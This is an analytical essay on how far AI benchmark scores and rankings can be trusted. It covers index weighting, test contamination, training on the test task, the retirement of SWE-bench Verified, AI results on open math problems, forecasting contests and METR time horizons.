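| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | No | Claude Opus 5.5 |

Artificial Analysis says it wants tests that resemble real use, leave room for improvement and are hard to game. In September, the firm dropped GPQA Diamond because it was saturated, and doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5 raised that weight to 60%. The firm also said it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major model launches, which weakens any suspicion that it timed a change to favor a new model.

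Artificial Analysis uses a more explicit rule for its separate indexes of professions such as law and finance, weighting capabilities by how often they come up in real tasks in each field.

A test's influence on the index depends on how its scores are scaled as well as on its listed weight. AA-Briefcase ranks models with Elo ratings, which come from comparing their work in pairs. To turn a rating into a test score, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. A lead of 100 Elo points is therefore worth five points on the test and 0.75 points on the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the test's influence without changing its listed weight.

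Removing easy questions has a similar effect. The full CritPt v2 has 70 physics questions, and the index leaves out 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. If two models solve all 30, leaving those questions out makes the gap between their scores 1.75 times as large. This separates the leading models better, but it also makes the same difference in ability look larger.

### What version 5 changed

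Version 5 added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, replaced or revised three other tests, and removed GDPval-AA, SciCode and the long-document test AA-LCR. Before September, the index had not included any of version 5's nine tests in their present form.

Claude Opus 5.5 kept the first place it had taken on September 22, with 58 points. GPT-6 Astra came second with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol third with 55. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was second on September 28 according to a headline on Artificial Analysis' *Articles* page, fell to fourth or lower. GPT-6.1 Sol is newer than that headline, but GPT-6 Astra had been on the index since early September, so it probably overtook Sonnet because the index changed.

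The order of the top two also depends on the weights. Astra leads Opus by four points on Terminal-Bench-Science and by about 11 on CritPt. Based on the rounded scores, raising the weight of science from 25% to roughly 35%, and cutting the other categories in proportion, would put Astra first. Routine maintenance can change a score by more than Opus's one-point lead. When the firm updated its graders and some task versions in August, most scores changed by less than a point, but Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

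The largest change was for open-weight models. The best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had yet to release, was three points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5. About seven of those 12 points come from HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, where the gap was widest. Neither of these tests is private, so the evidence is mixed on whether the gap grew because developers of open-weight models had prepared for public tests and their models did worse once more of the questions were private.

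Version 5 also spreads models out more in general. The difference between scores at the lowest and highest effort settings grew from 10 to 20 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 20 to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A similar increase would turn a three-point gap into four to six points, so the wider spread explains only part of the change. The rest could come from real weaknesses in the areas that now count for more, less preparation for the new tests, or both.

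Comparing scores from different versions of the index doesn't measure progress. The top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 came out in January 2026, as The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reported, but the models hadn't become worse. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* therefore records the date and version with every score. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track capability over time on one continuous scale.

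### What more tests can't repair

An ability that nobody has written a test for has no weight in any pooled scale. The Artificial Analysis index consists mainly of English text tests, and the firm reports results on other languages separately. A shortage of benchmarks that work across a wide range of models, especially outside programming and mathematics, limited the analysis in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. A model could become much better or worse at negotiating or teaching without changing its ECI, unless the tested abilities changed too.

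The available tests also depend partly on what models can do. Researchers tend to write benchmarks for tasks that models are just starting to manage, since a test on which every model scores zero isn't much use. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally* argues that this could distort estimates of progress. Ho and colleagues found that progress roughly doubled in speed from about April 2024, and time horizons showed a similar acceleration. The essay suggests that both findings could reflect the same measurement flaw, in which case neither would independently confirm the other.

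Pooling also can't remove the effects of preparation that raises scores on all the tests. Suppose each score has an independent error of about six points, and preparation adds three points to every score. Averaging 36 tests reduces the independent error to about one point, which makes the result look more precise, but the average is still three points too high.

Private questions protect against memorized answers, but not against practice on similar tasks. A developer that can't see the questions in FrontierCode can still train its model on thousands of other code changes. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the field knows much better how to raise scores than how to create meaningful benchmarks for the most advanced models. If the practice helps only with tasks in the style of the test, a pool of tests in that style won't reveal that the gain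 is limited to them.

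## Experiments that change the test or the preparation

Experiments can show whether a gain is limited to one test or one style of task. Researchers can keep the same models and change the test, for example by writing new questions of the same kind or presenting the old ones in a different format. They can also keep the test and give every model the same preparation for it, which removes the advantage of models whose developers prepared them more.

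### New images for old tests

The best-known rebuilt tests come from image recognition. By 2019, researchers had competed for almost a decade on the same images from ImageNet and from CIFAR-10, a test with tiny pictures in ten categories. They kept adjusting their models to score well on those images, so some of the apparent progress might have been limited to them. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new versions of both tests by repeating the original procedures (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period and had online workers check the labels under the original instructions.

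Every model did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. But the order of the models hardly changed. The top ImageNet model fell to third and the fourth rose to first, although both scored 72.2% on the new images. AlexNet, the network that began the deep-learning boom in 2012, ranked 64th on both versions.

Chance can't explain the drops, because the margin of error on 10,000 new images is only about one point. The newest models lost the least, whereas they should have lost the most if the cause were years of adjustment to the old images. Each one-point gain on the old ImageNet images corresponded to a gain of 1.1 points on the new ones, and for CIFAR-10 the corresponding gain was 1.7 points. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images they had collected,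 the scores almost exactly matched the original ImageNet scores.

The figure of 1.7 makes the newer models look a little too good, because their scores on the old CIFAR-10 images had almost no room left to rise. The best model in the study's summary made one-ninth as many errors as the weakest on the old images, and one-sixth as many on the new ones. By that measure, the newer models lost some of their advantage, but most of it carried over to the new images.

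### New arithmetic problems

GSM8K, a test of grade-school math problems, raised the same worry about language models. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from AI. The new problems closely matched the old ones. People asked to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new ones may have been slightly easier.

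Some models still lost up to eight points. Phi and Mistral models of almost every size did worse on the new problems, as did several obscure models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lost little or nothing.

Uneven drops like these can change the order of models with close scores, which hardly happened on ImageNet. A model that loses six points will fall behind one that loses none if it led by less than six. Models that were far apart should keep their order. Even the models with the biggest drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost six points but still solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

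Memorization explains only part of the drops. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops showed little sign of having memorized the questions, while the Llemma models had seen a few of them in training and had almost no drop. Hugh Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar problems or chose which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score.

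The leading models may have seen the questions before, even though they did well. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have kept the test out of the training data for that model alone. More likely, a model that can solve almost any problem of this kind gains little from remembering particular ones, so its score would be accurate even if its training data was contaminated.

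### Changing the format

Researchers can also keep a test's questions the same and change how they ask or mark them. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) made small changes to multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, including reordering the answer choices and changing how they determined which answer a model had selected. These changes moved models by up to eight places in the ranking, though a model can move that far on a crowded leaderboard without a large change in its score.

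Later work found that question format can affect comparisons between generations of models. A tester can list four answers and ask the model to pick one, or show only the question and check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. The second method is called a cloze test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared models from before and after November 2023 on MMLU. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored about seven points higher when the choices were listed. In the cloze version, the gap was less than one point and wasn't statistically significant. The newer models had become better at multiple-choice questions, but there was no sign that they knew more for the same amount of computation.

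The scoring method also affects whether a benchmark can separate recent AI agents. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) rescored published attempts at eight agent benchmarks in different ways. On ALE-Bench, where each attempt earns a contest score, the scores separate the top ten agents. If an attempt instead passes whenever it matches the median human, all ten tie. Hu also reran part of Terminal-Bench and found that models with the same pass rate could differ more than tenfold on a quantity that pass-or-fail tests do not measure. A benchmark can therefore seem saturated even though its tasks would still separate the models under a different scoring method.

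### Practice on a type of task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues distinguish contamination from "training on the test task", which means using knowledge of what a test involves when training a model, much as a student might practice on questions similar to those on the exam. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer material to the training text, or choose the mix of training text that gives the best benchmark scores.

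Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider this kind of practice misconduct, and they doubt that anyone could detect or prevent it. They compare it to high-altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organizers didn't ban the training, and other athletes took it up. By the same reasoning, comparing models fairly means giving them all the same practice.

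The study covers 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Newer models have usually had more training computation, which raises scores by itself, so the researchers fitted this equation:

A = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here A is accuracy, r is the score from guessing, C is the computation used in training, and c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The number of interest is θ, the gap between newer and older models trained with the same computation.

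They then fine-tuned every model, which means training it a little further on a particular kind of material. For multiple-choice tests, they used about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. These are the gaps before and after:

| Test | Gap between newer and older models | Gap after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
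| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC (school science), choices listed | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag (common sense), choices listed | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

None of the remaining gaps was statistically significant. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, as one would expect if the newer ones had already had this practice.

Results on ARC and HellaSwag help rule out contamination as the main cause. Both are normally cloze tests, and in that form newer and older models did about equally well. The gap of more than 11 points appeared only when the researchers listed the answer choices. If the newer models had memorized the questions, they should have had an advantage in both versions.

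The researchers also created a gap on purpose. They tuned a copy of each older model and compared the copies with the originals. The tuned copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When the researchers then tuned both groups, the gaps shrank to 0.6 points.

The adjustment also changed how different companies' models compared. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models beat Meta's Llama 2 models trained with similar amounts of computation. The Pythia models, a research family whose training text contained little test-like material, did no better than guessing. After equal practice, all three families followed nearly the same trend.

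Practice can explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Older models began to score better than guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² training operations. After training on 64,000 practice questions, they did so at about 5.6 × 10²⁰, or roughly 1/23 as many. Smaller models evidently had some of the relevant knowledge but couldn't yet use it in a multiple-choice test.

The newer models could still be better than the older ones despite these results, because the gaps are for equal computation and developers were also using more of it. Even at equal computation, some progress remained after the adjustment. The researchers measured the area between the best scores available before November 2023 and the best available afterward, across different amounts of computation. Equal practice reduced this area from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. Newer models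 could also be much smaller for the same score. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B with similar training computation, and a smaller model costs much less to run.

The adjustment may also remove real improvements. If a developer made a model better at arithmetic by training it on better mathematical material, training an older model on 600,000 mathematics problems could teach it the same skill. The gap would then close even though the newer model really was better at arithmetic at release. The MMLU result is more convincing because the cloze test gives the same result without any tuning. GSM8K has no such check, so its 19-point gap could partly be a gain in mathematical skill.

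### Equal practice on 24 benchmarks

If unequal practice distorts rankings, removing it should make benchmarks agree more. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 models and 24 benchmarks in subjects including language, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine. They tuned a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 copies in all, on up to 50,000 of that benchmark's practice questions. They then ran each copy on the benchmark's test questions.

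They measured agreement with Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, these averages imply the following shares of model pairs in opposite orders:

| Comparison | τ as released | Pairs reversed | τ after tuning | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two benchmarks | 0.52 | 24% | 0.76 | 12% |
| Two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 23% | 0.84 | 8% |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) and another benchmark | 0.23 | 39% | 0.74 | 13% |

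Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. If scores are normally distributed, the overall change corresponds to a rise in Spearman's rank correlation from roughly 0.71 to 0.92. The general factor also became stronger, with the first principal component explaining 70% of the variance in scores before tuning and 86% afterward (93% among the Qwen models alone).

When one model wins on science questions and another on common sense, the cause may be different preparation rather than different strengths. According to this study, about half of such reversals disappear when both models get the same practice. A developer that reports only the tests its model wins may therefore be showing where it prepared the model best.

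Tuning might create agreement artificially, such as by pushing all models toward the same habits. To check this, Guanhua Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text, on articles and papers from 2025 that none of the models could have seen in training. Among base models, rankings by perplexity before any tuning agreed well with benchmark rankings after tuning (τ of 0.78). The tuned rankings therefore reflect something already present in the base models. The evidence is weaker for models that developers had already trained to follow instructions (τ of 0.51).

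The models were small but varied widely in size, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. A wide range of ability makes benchmarks agree more, as an earlier section explained. That range can't explain the increase in agreement, because the same models appear before and after tuning, but agreement among models of similar size could be well below 0.76. The researchers also left out six benchmarks where tuning had gone wrong in some way, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. This was sensible, but it favors tests on which the method works. Most of the remaining tests were multiple choice.

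### Potential and performance

A company that plans to tune a model on its own data should measure what the model can do after tuning, which Guanhua Zhang and colleagues call its potential. Since the company will tune the model anyway, it should ignore any lead that tuning can erase. The same applies to a developer deciding which unfinished model to keep training.

Most people use a model as its developer released it. If one model writes better contracts because its developer trained it on thousands of them, a lawyer benefits from that training and has no reason to discount it, even if another model could have become as good. Guanhua Zhang and colleagues accept this, and recommend reporting potential alongside ordinary scores.

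But what a developer had a model practice matters even to people who never tune models. Few people need an assistant that answers multiple-choice questions. If a model gained seven points on MMLU through practice with that format, a user who asks ordinary questions gets almost no benefit. Practice on repairing software is more useful because people want software repaired. Whether a gain from practice should count therefore depends on how closely the test resembles the work users want done.

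It is less clear whether potential predicts how a model will do on a new task without tuning, which is what most users need to know. The τ of 0.76 measures agreement only between tuned rankings. A model could learn quickly from practice questions and still do badly on an unfamiliar request.

The method is also hard to apply to newly announced models, because many benchmarks no longer come with practice questions and some companies make it difficult for outsiders to tune their models. A developer could run the experiment on its own old and new models to measure how much of a reported gain remains when both have had the same practice.

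### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how both the test and the preparation can distort a widely used score. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, used real problems from 12 public Python projects, and many of its tasks were unfair. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of its tasks, with three checking each one. OpenAI rejected a task if any of the three found a serious flaw, which removed 68.3%. The most common problem, flagged in 61.1% of the tasks, was that the tests might fail correct work. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, on August 13, 2024.

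GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of tasks on the new version and 16% on the original. The model hadn't changed, so the whole increase came from the test. Choosing easier tasks could explain some of it, but GPT-4o's results also improved among tasks of similar difficulty. OpenAI warned even then that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training, because the projects were public.

Eighteen months later, on February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting the benchmark. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or of the test. It had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these:

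- In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task didn't mention. One task failed any solution that didn't include a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared only in the tests.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, where one would expect more flaws. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. Wang and colleagues' later audit, discussed above, found major or minor problems in 11.4% of all 500 tasks.

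A model that failed all 82 of those tasks could score at most about 84%. But the top seven models in Vals AI's September 2026 table each scored at least 95%. Assuming the tests were the same, each of them must have passed at least 57 of the flawed tasks. A good programmer might guess some of the hidden requirements from the surrounding code, but memory is another explanation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the task never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning named the software version that had introduced it. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, about as much as the top score had risen in the previous six months.

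OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software development. That seems reasonable for the last few points, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many points contamination had added. The conclusion also doesn't apply to all of the earlier progress. The score rose 41.7 points, from GPT-4o's 33.2% to 74.9% in mid-2025. The 82 flawed tasks can account for at most 16.4 of those points, so at least 25 came from other tasks. Contamination may have helped with some of those tasks too, but better models and scaffolds probably explain much of the rise.

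OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that recommendation after the audit described in the first section. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to July 8, 2026. In the meantime, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, OpenAI and Anthropic still reported SWE-bench scores when they launched GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, though both mentioned signs of memorization in notes to the scores.

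Ganhotra also objects that OpenAI published the findings of its two audits without saying which tasks were flawed, so outsiders can't recalculate scores excluding those tasks. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks, and a second score on the cleanest tasks. Some testers still run SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, for example, uses 484 of the tasks and labels the benchmark "Flawed".

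### When rankings survive

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote both studies of equal practice, argues that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores are wrong. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts most of the usual criticisms of benchmarks, including that researchers overfit to them and that they encourage gaming. But benchmarks also helped to drive decades of progress, which Hardt attributes to rankings carrying over to new data much better than scores do. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) sums up his view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable."

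Image recognition offers strong evidence that model rankings hold across datasets. Besides the results of Recht and colleagues, researchers have found that models rank similarly on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, despite the very different images. Others built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web pictures that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

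However, all of those models had equal preparation. Everyone who competed on ImageNet could use the same training images, and the ImageNot researchers trained every model on the same data. A flaw in such a test tends to affect all the models similarly. If every model scores 11 points lower on a harder set of images, their ranking stays the same.

Developers of language models choose their own training data, so the effect of preparation differs from model to model. As with the uneven drops on GSM1k, a ranking is reliable only if the models differ more in ability than in how much preparation affects their scores. Hardt recognizes this limit, and tuning the models equally is meant to restore the conditions that made ImageNet's rankings reliable.

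Hardt describes two other limits. Adding a weak model can change a single ranking based on many different tasks (see the section on theory). People may also soon be unable to grade the best models' work. AI judges could replace them, but they tend to favor their own answers. Statisticians can correct such biases using a small number of human judgments, but when the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgments would.

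Rankings of very close models are also unreliable, as the recalculated leaderboards showed. On SWE-bench Verified, Hu found that the scores of neighboring agents in the top ten differed by less than the error in the tests. Correcting those errors changed the order of neighbors no more than deleting a random sixth of each agent's successes did. The flawed tests therefore seem to have acted more like extra noise than a bias toward particular agents. That fits Hardt's view, at least for agents whose scores are far apart.

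## Evidence from outside benchmark suites

The checks described so far mostly compare benchmarks with each other. If models have improved as much as their scores suggest, they should also do better at tasks that no developer picked as a test, such as proving conjectures that have been open for decades. Someone still has to choose which of these tasks to count, and that choice can affect the result, as it can with benchmarks.

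### Open problems in mathematics

Open problems rule out the most obvious kind of contamination, because a model can't have memorized a proof that didn't exist. The mathematicians who posed them also weren't trying to make any model look good. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. On November 20, for example, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem, with the help of internal Claude models.

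An older study, AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, gives a sense of the normal pace. It collected conjectures from Wikipedia and estimated their half-life at about 100 years, meaning half would still be open a century after being proposed. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve about 0.35 of 100 problems in six months, roughly a ninetieth of djbinder's count. They would resolve about 21 in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, which fits djbinder's finding that the total was below 32. The half-life is a rough estimate because Wikipedia lists the conjectures that people remember, but the six-month difference is large enough that a rough estimate suffices.

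These results fit the rise in mathematics scores, including GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath. A few weeks before that model came out, OpenAI had used an internal version of it to solve ten problems on which the main result had not improved for at least a decade. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success. The ten results are no less impressive if other attempts failed, but nobody can estimate how likely the model is to solve the next problem without knowing how many did.

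*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to a model and published results on 372 of them on October 6. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 results as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems posed, and another 27% as solutions of special cases. It soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. The results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. The paper puts the success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement at 45%, so the rate evidently depends on which problems a developer tries and how much computing it uses on each.

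OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems itself, but outsiders can compare its results with lists that other people compiled. The results covered 90 of the 500 problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which language models ranked by comparing problems in pairs. These models included OpenAI's own, and 117 of the 500 problems are in number theory and arithmetic geometry. djbinder's ranking by mentions instead favors problems with a large literature. Both lists contain many problems that AI has solved, so the overall conclusion doesn't depend on which ranking method is used, although the exact share does.

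A fixed list of problems would be more useful for measuring progress from one model to the next. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems is meant for this. After OpenAI's first ten results, a commenter on Understanding AI wrote that three of the 50 problems had been solved, and thought those three were among the less interesting ones. The collection has its own bias, because it can include only problems, such as finding a particular matrix or curve, whose solutions a purpose-built program can check.

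djbinder found no evidence that AI succeeds mainly by searching for counterexamples, which would make its results a poor guide to general mathematical ability. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's October release.

Mathematicians' reactions also suggest that the proofs took more than a search. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer writes that OpenAI's model used one of his favorite constructions in solving two unrelated problems, and he calls the solutions "deeply creative". But all this evidence is about mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some uses to follow if people come to understand the new ideas.

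### Forecasting contests

Questions about the future also protect against contamination, because the answers don't exist yet when a model makes its prediction. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests between professional forecasters and bots, programs that usually combine language models with news searches. Metaculus sets the questions, on subjects from elections to space. In spring 2026, one was about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

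For the main comparison, Metaculus combines the predictions of ten professionals into one team and those of ten leading bots into another. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these scores:

| Season | Bot team's score per question | Professionals ahead by more than chance |
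|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is too large to be luck, since the 95% intervals for the two seasons (−28.63 to −11.41 and −4.87 to 2.37) don't overlap. The small change between spring and summer could easily be luck. In the spring contest, Metaculus picked the ten bots by their results on questions that the professionals hadn't answered, so luck in the selection doesn't inflate the bot team's score.

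The bot team and the professional team are now about equal, but individual bots still trail the best professionals. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the bot team's result also depends on having good bots.

These results are harder to connect to particular language models. Metaculus runs its own bots with the same prompt and different models, which makes for a fair comparison. In spring, the bot with GPT-5.1 scored 11.32 against the others, the one with GPT-5.2 scored 8.62, and the one with the older o3 scored 8.46. The intervals overlap heavily, so about 300 questions weren't enough to show that the newer models forecast better than o3. None of these bots reached the top ten of the full contest. The winner, according to its maker, ran several kinds of research in parallel and combined the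 results of multiple runs.

The software around a model has the same effect in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots. In the spring 2026 cup, Metaculus's own bot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a system from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best forecasters, and he has since changed his mind. In the summer cup, AI systems took the top two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

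A forecasting test can also measure something other than forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. On some questions, the test gives forecasters the current price from a prediction market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August, 442 had done worse than that price and none had reliably done better. A model could therefore get an excellent score on these questions by copying the price. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so its result doesn't have this weakness.

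### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has an even chance of succeeding. It isn't how long the model can work on its own, and models usually finish much faster than people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve of this kind:

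P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the curve from item response theory, except that the difficulty of a task comes from human working times instead of the models' own answers. People can understand the time horizon without knowing the test, and Ho and colleagues found that it closely tracks pooled benchmark scores.

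METR chooses the tasks, so developers can't pick the ones that suit their models. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR publishes its estimate for any public model once it is confident in it, which removes the usual worry about selective reporting.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) first estimated that models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November 2026. Horizons for public models had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people whom METR tested on its coding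 and optimization tasks.

The choice of tasks matters here too. In January 2026, METR revised its suite by adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and correcting others, for a total of 228. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows that GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and that one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes these differences to adding tasks without a strict selection rule, which slightly changed the mix of difficulties.

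Long tasks are also hard to time. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this is partly why the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's time horizons with different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. Plausible errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but doesn't change the growth rate. The growth rate would be wrong if METR had hired better people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check whether it had.

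A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do any job that takes a person 27 hours. When METR looked at other skills, including driving and using a computer, it found similar growth but very different horizons. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the data for many of these skills were weaker. The November update also includes tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues still found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

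### From passing tests to useful work

Code that passes a benchmark's tests can still be unacceptable to the people who would have to maintain it. METR asked software maintainers whether they would accept AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, and they rejected about half, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Their reasons included poor quality and failure to follow a project's conventions. At that rate, a model that passes 80% of the tasks would produce acceptable work on about 40%.

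This makes the level of the score misleading, but not necessarily the gain. If maintainers always reject half of the changes that pass the tests, a model that doubles its test score from 40% to 80% also doubles its share of acceptable work, from 20% to 40%. The gain would be an illusion only if the rejected share rose with the scores. Maintainers also reject some changes that people write, so part of the 50% may reflect how strict they are.

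Even acceptable code may not save time. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* recounts a METR trial with early-2025 models in which experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks from their own projects when they could use AI. Top scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising rapidly at the time. One likely reason for the contrast is that these developers knew their code very well. METR compares the people it times for its horizons to new hires or freelancers, who know little about a project beforehand, and a model can more easily save them time.

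The latest trial, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compares two models rather than AI with no AI. Researchers randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Because assignment was random, this is some of the most direct evidence that a newer model is more useful. But the trial was a pilot with one task, which METR chose, and the result was easy to measure, so it doesn't establish that Fable 5 would speed up a whole research project as much.

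Developers' records of their own work indicate lower capability than time horizons do. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that when its staff gave agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them. METR's longest time horizon, measured at roughly the same success rate, is about ten times as long as those tasks.

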